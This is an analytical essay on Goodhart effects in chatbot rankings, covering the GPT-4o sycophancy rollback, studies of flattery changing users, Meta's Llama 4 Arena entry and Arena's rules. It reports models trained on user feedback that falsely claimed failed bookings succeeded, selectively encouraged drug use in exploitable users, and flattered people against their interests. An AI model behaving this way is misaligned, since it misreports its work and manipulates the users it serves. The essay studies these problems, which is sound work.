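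An extremal effect would also explain how changes that each looked good could do harm together. Suppose the value of an answer depends on its agreeableness *w* as 2*w* − *w*², and each of three changes adds one unit of *w*. Starting from *w* = 0, any one change raises the value from 0 to 1, but all three together lower it to −3.

However, the changes may have looked good only because OpenAI's tests couldn't detect sycophancy. A change that made the model slightly more sycophantic would still have passed the same tests and the same kind of A/B test. The separate results are therefore weak evidence that each change was harmless.

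On the causal reading, agreement itself never did users much good. Agreement and approval are correlated in the data because users approve of correct answers, and correct answers often agree with users who are right. A model trained on approval can learn to agree whether or not the user is right, which raises approval without adding anything of value. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes sycophancy as the exploitation of features that were correlated with reward in the training data. A causal effect also requires an intervention, and OpenAI clearly intervened on the model.

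The primary reward signal complicates the extremal reading. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, weakening the one that restrained sycophancy makes the sum a worse proxy. The model may then have gone wrong because OpenAI was optimising for something different, even if it optimised no harder than before. In Karwowski and colleagues' terms, the proxy would have moved further from the true reward, which makes a fall in true reward more likely at any given optimisation pressure. The update was a further push in the same direction only if the thumbs signal alone is treated as the proxy.

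OpenAI could test the two readings against each other by training several copies of the earlier model, changing only the weight of the thumbs signal, and having experts grade the answers. If the effect is extremal, the grades should rise with small weights and fall with large ones. If agreement is worth nothing, the grades shouldn't rise at all, unless the signal also teaches the model something useful. A causal effect can also get worse at high weights, so OpenAI would have to compare the retrained copies' answers with equally popular ones picked from the unaltered model. Higher grades for the unaltered model's answers would mean that the retraining did the harm.

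OpenAI has published nothing this detailed. Its account doesn't include the weights of the reward signals, figures from the A/B test, measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, or the effect of removing one change while keeping the rest. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". So the claim that the thumbs signal caused the incident, which many retellings treat as established, goes beyond the evidence. The signal probably contributed, but a weaker primary signal might have caused much of the sycophancy without it.

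The extremal reading seems to better explain why a problem OpenAI had long discussed became intolerable in one update, and the causal reading seems to better explain how the model won approval. The two are compatible because a little unearned agreement may do users almost no harm, while a lot of it does real harm. Both readings also depend on the assumption that users' judgement stayed the same while the model changed, but flattery may affect their judgement too.

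### Testing for sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, block launches over problems of behaviour or personality even when the A/B results look good, and let volunteers try some models before release. Unlike the A/B test, a direct test for sycophancy gives the developer a measure that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased.

How much such a test detects depends on its definition of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a narrow one, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. This makes sycophancy easy to measure, because the tester knows the right answer and can count how often the model endorses the false belief. The paper also treats the strength of training and the number of answers in best-of-*n* selection as optimisation pressure, so researchers can check whether the rate of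 sycophancy rises as either increases.

But much of what went wrong with GPT-4o didn't involve false beliefs. Someone furious with a colleague may have every fact right and still be badly served by a model that encourages them to send an insulting message. A model could pass a test based on false beliefs and still do this. Catching it requires a judgement about what would be good for that person, which a thumbs-up doesn't provide.

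## Flattery that changes the person who rates

The voters in the earlier sections had fixed tastes, such as a preference for long answers, but flattery may change what voters like. Someone who is told every day for a month that their instincts are excellent could come to expect it and start marking down any model that disagrees with them.

Discussions of sycophancy often conflate exploiting a rater with altering one. A model *exploits* a rater when it plays on a weakness the rater already had. It *alters* a rater when contact with it changes how that person rates later. Both raise approval, but only altering the rater leaves their judgements less useful than before once the developer stops training for approval.

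### A test for rater change

To test whether a flattering model changes people's preferences or only appeals to those they already have, a researcher could ask people to rate a fixed set of answers, some flattering and some plain. Half the people, chosen at random, would then use a flattering model for a few weeks while the other half used a neutral one, and everyone would rate the same answers again. If ratings of the flattering answers rise relative to the plain ones only in the first group, the model has changed how those people rate.

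Keeping the answers fixed rules out the explanation that the model got better at pleasing people. Ratings of the plain answers show whether someone has become more generous with marks in general, and the second group shows which changes would have happened anyway.

The test also has to follow the same people over time, because the average user can change even if no individual does. Suppose half the users give agreement a weight of 2 in their ratings and the other half give it no weight. If half of the second group leaves, the average weight rises from 1 to 1.33. Training on the remaining users' ratings will produce a more flattering model whether the average rose because some users left or because individuals changed, but only in the second case did the product change how the people who stayed rate.

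### The feedback in two lines

An invented example shows how the two cases diverge. An answer without flattery is worth 10 to the user, and an amount of flattery *a* lowers that value by *a*²/2. The user, however, adds *w* × *a* to the rating, where *w* is the weight they put on agreement. The rating is therefore 10 − *a*²/2 + *wa*, which is highest when *a* equals *w*, so a developer who trains for ratings will end up there. If the weight also grows with the flattery received, each round of training and use follows two lines:

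$$a_t = w_t$$
$$w_{t+1} = w_t + k\,a_t$$

The constant *k* is how strongly flattery alters the user. With *k* = 0.5 and a starting weight of 1, four rounds look like this:

| Round | Weight and flattery | Real value | Rating of the current model | Rating of a fixed answer with *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
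| 4 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 15.7 | 12.9 |

If *k* were zero, every row would be the same as the first, and users would lose half a point of value to exploitation and no more. With *k* = 0.5, the loss accelerates while the ratings keep improving. The last column tests for rater change because the answer in it stays the same.

Nobody has measured *k*, and it could be negative if people tire of compliments. The effect might also wear off. If users lose a fraction *d* of the excess weight they have acquired each round, the weight eventually stops growing if *d* is larger than *k*. With *d* = 0.75 and *k* = 0.5, it levels off at 3, and the user still gets an answer worth only 5.5.

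### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the best-known evidence that flattery affects people. The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a signature. The researchers also selected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of them.

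In the headline result, the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48% above that. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives this second difference in percentage points. If that is right, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions, more than twice the human rate.

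Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then measured the consequences. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of live chat. Everyone then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

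| Flattering reply compared with critical reply | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the model's competence 6% to 8% more and its moral integrity 6% to 9% more. They were also 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

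The results in the table show that people changed, at least in the live chat, where they came away with a different view of their own conduct. The ratings of quality and trust show only that people were pleased, since people who like agreement would give those ratings even if the conversation hadn't changed them. Intended reuse is also closer to a sign of pleasure than of change, because people can want more of something pleasant without having developed a new taste for it.

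In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply lower and trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery swayed their judgement of the dispute just as much.

Cheng and colleagues report no second round in which participants rated the same answers again, so the experiments don't establish rater change as the test defines it. They do suggest one plausible way it could happen. Someone who has become surer that the quarrel was their sister's fault will probably think less of the next answer that takes the sister's side. It is not known whether this would carry over to answers about other matters or last until the following week.

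The size of the effects also depends on what the flattering model is compared with. The researchers had the critical model disapprove of the user because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral model that presented several views without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering model didn't make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that a milder comparison gives a smaller effect.

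In a reply published in *Science* in July, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments establish a causal link and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preference. Meng's main complaint, in the passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that the human baseline, highly rated comments from strangers, may be blunter than ordinary conversation, in which people flatter each other too. Less sycophancy might also make a model seem less empathetic and put people off using it.

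In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single baseline is right, since users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They used people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users expect neutrality, and they got similar results with online crowd workers. The choice of baseline affects how excessive the models' agreement appears, but it has little bearing on the three experiments, which compared one reply with another and needed no human baseline.

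### Weeks of use and the protests over GPT-4o

If flattery changes the people who rate models, the change should be clearer over time. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing this. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or to no model. People assigned a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship. The flattering model had the same instructions throughout and kept no memory of earlier chats, so its flattery stayed roughly constant while the users had time to change.

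If the weight on agreement had grown as in the two-line model, ratings of this constant flattery should have climbed. Participants did feel more understood by the flattering model as the weeks went by, and this rating rose faster than it did with the neutral model. But other ratings after each session, such as how good people felt, stayed flat or declined slightly. The answers varied from session to session, so this isn't the full test, but it is evidence against a large *k*, at least over three weeks.

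The flattering model weakened people's preference for getting personal advice from friends and family. Participants generally still preferred them to the AI, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. The difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a one-time change than a feedback loop that strengthens over time. Participants in the flattering group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

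In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to survey 981 people before and after 28 days of daily ChatGPT use. The share who would choose AI to discuss a personal issue rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The researchers assigned conversation topics at random. The share choosing AI rose by about 12 percentage points among people told to discuss personal matters and hardly changed among those given impersonal topics, so the personal conversations seem to have caused the shift.

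It is less clear that flattery caused the change in preference. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose to talk to AI afterwards, but they may also have been the people who confided more. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study could not compare it with a less flattering model. The preferences are self-reported, and more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis. As in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a person can change their mind about whom to talk to without changing how they would rate a given answer.

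*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries two years after they had rated AI answers for an earlier dataset. Models trained on the old ratings were more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The returning participants still preferred them to the untrained model, so they had evidently not turned against such answers. But they were rating new conversations, so the comparison can't show whether their taste for such answers had grown. Having them rate some of the old answers again would have come close to showing this, though without random assignment it couldn't have separated a flattering model's influence from other changes over the two years.

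Users' protests over GPT-4o are weaker evidence. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many people objected, some as if they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the older model for paying subscribers. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so the protesters were defending a less flattering version. The protests show that some users were attached to the model, but not how many, because contented users rarely protest. They also don't show whether people missed the flattery. Some may have missed a writing style or a way of working they had built around the model. Attachment also doesn't imply that anyone's standards had changed, since a person can be attached to something that suited them from the start.

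### Models trained on simulated users

Researchers have also studied how a model responds to the people who rate it. They mostly use language models to play the users, because training a model to mislead real people would be expensive and hard to justify.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or theft among users who would reward it for that. Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the model identified them from cues in their profiles and behaved well with everyone else.

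This is nearly all exploitation, because the simulated users had their weaknesses from the start. Only one of the four settings had users whose later ratings depended on the model's advice. The user in that setting wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they try it, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues built the link between advice and later ratings into this setting, which they call unrealistic.

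In a newer experiment, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead varied the simulated users with whom they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from zero to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, the model sided with posters who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. When training included no such users, the model sided with about a third of these posters, the same as before training.

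The model couldn't identify which users wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everybody. Endorsement rose almost as much for posters who asked to be told if they were wrong as for those who asked for nothing. The model still distinguished guilty posters from innocent ones as well as before, but it had lowered its threshold for taking someone's side. When the researchers stated the user's goal during training, the model mostly flattered users who wanted flattery, much as in the earlier experiment. Standard sycophancy benchmarks largely missed the change in both experiments, which is a reason for caution about the launch tests described in the previous section.

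These users had fixed goals too, but the result gives a rough idea of how strong a feedback loop would be. If every 10-point rise in validation-seekers adds 3.5 points of endorsement, and each of those points turns one more user in a hundred into a validation-seeker, an initial rise of 10 points would add 3.5, then 1.2, then 0.4, for a total rise of about 15 points. The increases would stop shrinking only if each point of endorsement created nearly three points of new validation-seekers. Nobody has measured how many validation-seekers a point of endorsement creates, and the 3.5-point figure comes from one small model and one kind of simulated user. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users reproduce people's overall ranking of models fairly well but match individual judgements badly and behave differently from people in long conversations.

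In real preference data, raters may also favour flattery less than these simulations assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examined votes from Chatbot Arena and two other datasets, found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

There also seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants, if anything, disliked a chatbot that researchers had made more sycophantic than the standard one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three models, 54.6% chose the flattering one. The results are compatible because, in the second study, one of the other models had been stripped of validation and the other argued back. People may like roughly as much flattery as companies already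 supply. In the two-line model, this is the point where *a* equals *w*, and more flattery would lower ratings unless *w* also rose.

### Causal or adversarial?

A change in raters is a causal Goodhart effect if nobody intends it. For example, a developer trains a model on ratings of single answers, the model flatters users, and their standards drift as a side effect. Ratings then rise because training has changed how users rate, without any matching rise in real value. Manheim and Garrabrant's closest category is metric manipulation, though here the developer changes the raters instead of the ratings.

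The effect is adversarial if the developer or the model uses it for a goal of its own. An example would be a company that flatters users to make them harder to please elsewhere, so that they return. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers deliberately trained models to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. His account describes exploitation, because the company gave in to a taste that users already had. There is no comparable evidence that a company set out to create that taste.

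The model would be the adversary only if it flattered people now because of how they will rate it later. If the reward for an answer depends only on the rating of that answer, a model gains nothing in training by making the user easier to please next week. It would gain if rewards covered weeks of conversation. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

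They also found that the reasoning their models wrote before answering often showed a willingness to manipulate the user, nearly always with the excuse that it was for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is poor evidence that the model has a goal of manipulating users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels. Training on ratings could then reinforce those habits without any plan on the model's part.

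The causal reading therefore fits the current evidence better and needs fewer assumptions. It could become wrong as companies train on longer periods of use, or if a company learns that flattery changes its users and starts relying on that effect.

### When a changed preference is legitimate

People's tastes change, often for the better. Someone who had never talked about their worries may find that it helps and want to do it again. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the general point that persuasion alone is not manipulation, because users can benefit from changing their views for good reasons. Shi and colleagues' participants may be an example. After five minutes with an AI, they rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, which could just mean that they had learned something about it.

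The objection is about how the goal is defined. In the two-line model, the round 4 answer is worth 4.3 because flattery is assumed only to do harm, but the user sincerely rates the answer at 15.7. If the user's new taste is as good a guide to their interests as the old one, there is no Goodhart effect, and the developer has served them well. More ratings can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether the ratings still reflect the user's interests.

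A preference is suspect if it rests on a false belief, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair" when it was only echoing them. The preference for the flattering model in Ibrahim and colleagues' study is less suspect, because the people who chose it seem to have known roughly what they were getting. They said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

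When flattery makes someone less willing to mend a quarrel, it also affects the other person, who never rated anything. In the three-week study, the flattering model slightly lowered users' satisfaction with other people and did no more for their emotional well-being than the neutral or challenging one. Users got little in return beyond the conversations themselves.

A developer could also ask users before their first conversation how much they want a model to agree with them, and compare their answers with what they choose some months later. If the two differ, the developer could show them both answers, explain what kind of model they had been using in between, and ask which preference to follow.

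## Adversarial effects: developers and voters who act on the measure

A developer who asks users which of their preferences to follow is trying to learn what is good for those users, while one who mainly wants first place on Arena only needs to know what wins votes. In the second case, Arena is the regulator in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, and the developer is an agent with a different goal.

Companies advertise their Arena ranks. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, said when presenting Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 that it came first in every Arena ranking, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*. The article summarises a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester, who uses the term "arena gaming" to mean optimising a model only to raise its rank.

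### What a developer can do with a known measure

An agent can produce any of the other three Goodhart effects on purpose. A developer can worsen the regressional effect by entering more variants, or produce a causal effect by adding cues that voters like. It can also produce an extremal effect by making responses longer and more cheerful than any in earlier battles, since nobody knows whether votes still track quality at those levels.

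In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, the agent finds a factor that affects the measure but that the regulator overlooked, perhaps because it had hardly varied before. Emojis are a plausible example. They were rare in Arena answers in 2024, so leaving them out of style control made little difference. The omission matters much more once a developer puts emojis in most of its model's answers.

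How much a developer games a leaderboard depends on how much it values a high rank. Suppose that padding an answer by an amount *a* raises the model's score by *a* and lowers the answer's value to users by *a*²/2. A developer that weighs its users' loss in full, but also values each point of score at *r*, will maximise *ra* − *a*²/2. It will therefore set *a* equal to *r*, and users will lose *r*²/2. Doubling *r* quadruples their loss. The first bit of padding barely harms users, so even a small reward makes some padding worthwhile to the developer.

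### The Llama 4 submission

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, for anyone to download. Maverick appeared in second place on Arena, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, missed that phrase and at first took the ranked model to be the one Meta had released. He later corrected his post.

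Arena already had a rule that seems to exclude such an entry. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) said the leaderboard would include only models that third parties could download, access through an API or use as a public service. Third parties could use a model called Llama 4 Maverick, but not the version that earned the score.

Arena responded on 8 April, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena promised to update its rules and to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis.

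Meta told TechCrunch that it often tries out several variants and that the one whose score it advertised was optimised for chat, AiNews reported. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality some users had noticed on services that were still adjusting their setups. Meta did not explain in either reply why it released a different version.

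By 12 April the released version ranked 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

A low Arena rank doesn't mean the released Maverick is a bad model. The Decoder noted that the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ranked below some older systems, and that the score differences were often small. On an index of seven tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, Maverick scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. It did badly on questions about long stories, answering 28% correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its value to users therefore depended heavily on the task. The score that Meta advertised was not based on the released model's answers.

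For Arena, this was an adversarial effect close to metric manipulation, because Meta attached a high score to the Maverick name without changing the released model. Private testing of 27 variants before the launch may also have raised the experimental version's score by luck, but vote noise is far too small to explain a fall of 30 places by itself.

### How much of the gap was style

Given the published battles, style is the obvious explanation for why the experimental version ranked second and the released version 32nd. Style control, which adjusts the rankings for length and formatting, partly tests this explanation. With that adjustment, the experimental version fell only to fifth. Length and formatting could explain the whole gap only if the same adjustment raised the released version from 32nd to about fifth.

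GPT-5.3's jump on Compar:IA showed that a rise that large is possible, but the best-known changes on Arena were much smaller. Length and formatting probably explain part of the gap but leave much of it unexplained. Calculating their exact share would require the released version's rank with style control, which The Decoder doesn't give.

The experimental version scored 1417 in the ordinary ranking and 1307 with style control. This 110-point drop indicates how much style helped only when compared with how far rival models' scores moved, because a Bradley-Terry regression determines only the differences between models, and adding style terms can shift the whole scale.

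Style may still account for some of the unexplained part. The control at the time did not adjust for emojis or tone, and the experimental entry also fell when Arena took those into account. The rest could be a real difference in how well the two versions hold a conversation. If so, Meta had a better chat model than the one it released, and voters were right to prefer it. Expert grading of both versions' answers to the same prompts, with the formatting removed, would help distinguish these explanations.

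### What Meta's former chief scientist said

As he was leaving Meta to found his own company, Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in those involved.

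This is the strongest public evidence about motive, because LeCun was a senior employee at the time and spoke on the record. It still calls for caution, because Al-Dahle headed generative AI at Meta and LeCun may not have witnessed the decisions himself. LeCun also had little reason to protect the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an interview full of complaints about Meta's AI operation.

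His account nevertheless fits what Meta had published, and it suggests that the practice went beyond Arena. If a company reports the best of several versions on each test, the results can be misleading even when every score is accurate, because no single version may have achieved them all. Suppose one version scores 90 on chat and 60 on mathematics, and another scores 60 on chat and 90 on mathematics. The company can report 90 on both, although each version averages 75.

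### Voters as agents

Voters can also have goals, such as wanting a favourite company to win. Studies have found that crowd votes can be manipulated. Dishonest votes change the measure but not the models, so the harm comes when people rely on a false ranking.

Arena's main defence is to hide the models' names until the visitor has voted. Its video leaderboards ran on a chat server that revealed the names after two votes on the same pair of clips, so Arena counted only the votes cast before then. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena also reserves the right to change how often a model appears in order to protect the leaderboard's integrity. It publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, and says this lets anyone audit the results.

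ZDNet Korea reports that Arena's founders expected attempts to manipulate the evaluation because competition between developers is so fierce. According to TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, they also argue that developers can't game Arena the way they might a static benchmark. This is mostly true of memorised answers, since visitors keep writing new prompts. It is less reassuring about voter bias, because voters can keep the same preferences when the prompts change.

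Outsiders can't easily tell how well the defences work. In a public audit, they can check whether the released votes produce the published scores, but the vote data doesn't include voters' motives.

### Arena's customers

Arena now earns its money from companies that it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, with detailed analysis of how models perform among its visitors. Annualised revenue reached $30 million in December and $100 million in June 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so the figure is a projection of current sales over a year, not subscription revenue. UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* reports that investors put in another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

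One worry is that developers who pay Arena might get a better rank. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that Arena's business depends on buyers believing that nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard, and that even the appearance of bias could damage both sides of the business. Sacra treats this as a risk to trust and doesn't claim that payments have changed any score.

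Arena responds that it is neutral and that its methods are open. When it first took venture funding, LMArena pledged to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". Its founders have spoken of "structural neutrality" when asked whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. In October 2026 the company said the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use (ITHome, *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*).

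The open code makes crude favouritism harder, since outsiders can check the calculation. Arena also has a commercial reason to avoid it. Many of its customers compete with each other, and a company that learned a rival had bought a higher score would have good reason to leave.

Competition between Arena's customers doesn't protect against rules that suit all of them. Private testing, for example, suits a large developer and its rivals because none of them wants the scores of its rejected variants published. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still gives the results of an anonymous test privately to the developer, who can withdraw the model before the test is complete. LMSYS allowed anonymous testing long before it had anything to sell, so Arena doesn't necessarily keep the rule for money, but the company now has a financial reason not to change it.

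Arena also earns more when developers work harder to win votes. Its chief executive told TechCrunch that it competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human ratings for refining models, and LMArena (2026) says that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models for users' preferences. Everyone gains from this extra work if votes track value to users, but Arena is paid even if the work goes into exploiting voters' biases.

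In October Arena added an alignment category, which may give developers something else to work on. It covers actions the user didn't authorise, false attributions and false claims to have completed a task. OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth. TechCrunch asked about both companies, among others, so this order doesn't suggest that Arena favours paying customers over others. How much the category helps will depend on whether Arena can detect these faults when the user was satisfied.

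### Gaming or service

LMArena argues that pre-release testing helps companies find their best models, and the same argument could justify tuning for votes. People use chat models for conversation, and a company that tunes a model on their votes is trying to give them what they asked for. LMArena says each developer decides how much to value human preference. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick, its score would have applied to a model people could use, and critics could have objected only that voters like the wrong things.

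Meta could have released the chatty version if it believed that version served people better, so its decision to release a different one is some evidence that it didn't. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers who download an open model often want a plain one they can adapt, while a chat app may need something livelier. But if the two versions had different uses, that is also a reason to give them separate entries on the leaderboard.

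Meta did mention an experimental version in its announcement and in the full name of the Arena entry. Willison, who follows these releases closely, missed it at first, so a phrase in a launch post is evidently not enough disclosure. Cohere, whose researchers led the audit of private testing, complained more generally that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version of a model would match the publicly available one.

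Arena has since tightened its rules. A developer who wants a score before its model is available elsewhere must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena also marks every score from a pre-release test as preliminary until it has enough new votes, regardless of how many variants the developer tested. In 2025 it had proposed a threshold of ten variants for this label.

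These rules would have caught the Maverick swap, though perhaps only after the launch, when the high score had already influenced opinions of the model. But the policy lets developers choose the system prompt for a public model's entry without publishing it, so the same model can write long, cheerful answers on Arena and plain ones elsewhere.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asks for a footnote beside a top-ranked model with the number of variants the developer tested and each one's score. Readers could then see whether a whole family of models did well or one version happened to suit the voters.

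Disclosure can show what tuning a model for votes achieved. If Meta had entered both versions of Maverick under separate names from the start, readers could have compared their scores on launch day and decided which one they wanted. But disclosure can't make votes a better guide to value. If every developer openly tuned its models to write longer answers, users would still have to read the padding.

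## Which effects fade and which grow as selection intensifies

Developers who compete for votes have reasons to select and train harder over time. As they do, some Goodhart effects get worse and others almost disappear, depending on what changes. A developer can test more variants, collect more votes on each one, run more rounds of selection and release, or train more on the votes themselves. The stakes can also rise, so that a high score brings in more money or attention.

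In the table below, only one of these things changes at a time. Vote noise and voter bias are both regressional effects, but they have separate rows because they behave very differently.

| Effect | More variants | More votes per variant | More rounds | More training on the signal | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional: vote noise | Grows slowly, as more entries mean more chances of luck | Fades, as errors average out | Stays at one round's worth, as each version gets new votes | Fades with fresh votes, grows if the model fits old ones | Grows if developers enter more variants |
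| Regressional: voter bias | Grows alongside quality | Persists, as voters' tastes stay the same | Grows, as new versions inherit it | Turns causal, as training adds what voters favour | Grows, as developers look for what suits voters |
| Extremal | Usually small, as tens of variants seldom reach extremes | Persists, as votes don't show where value peaks | Grows, as each round starts further out | Grows, as training can leave the familiar range | Grows, as developers push further |
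| Causal | None, as choosing alters no variant | None by itself | Grows if developers tune each version on votes | Grows, as training adds cues without value | Grows, as padding pays better |
| Adversarial | Grows if developers hide losing scores | Dilutes false votes but doesn't stop tuning for rank | Grows, as developers learn how the measure works | Grows if developers train for rank | Grows, as gaming pays better |
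| Rater change | Little, as a battle is brief | Little, for the same reason | Grows if users live with each version between rounds | Grows if training produces more flattery | Grows if companies profit more from attachment |

An effect is self-limiting if it shrinks, or stops harming users, as selection intensifies or data accumulate. Vote noise comes closest to this. In Arena's overall text ranking for 5–11 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had a margin of error of ±9 points after 4,892 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of ±3 after 79,415. More votes also dilute dishonest ones, since a hundred false votes make up 10% of 1,000 votes but only 0.1% of 100,000.

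Higher stakes affect scores indirectly, by giving developers a reason to make the other four changes in ways that raise their models' rank. In the padding example from the previous section, users lost four times as much when a point of score became twice as valuable to the developer.

### Ten rounds of selection

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants, releases the winner, builds 27 new variants from it, and does this ten times. In every pool, real quality, voter bias and vote noise vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Vote noise of that size corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √300, or 17.3 points. The best of 27 variants scores on average 2.00 standard deviations, or 34.6 points, above the pool's mean, and each source contributes about 11.5 of those points.

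New variants of the winning model inherit its quality and its fit with voters' biases, but not the luck in its score, because they get new votes.

| Part of the lead over the first pool's average | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 11.5 | 115 |
| Voter bias | 11.5 | 115 |
| Vote noise in the latest score | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Noise falls from a third of the lead to about 5%, so the developer's scores hold up better and better on fresh votes. This doesn't show that the scores measure quality, because half of the lasting gain is still bias. The final model would beat an average variant from the first pool in 79% of battles, but only in 66% if people voted on quality alone.

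The calculation assumes that new variants inherit the winner's traits in full, that every pool is as varied as the first, and that bias doesn't reduce quality. None of these assumptions will hold exactly in real development.

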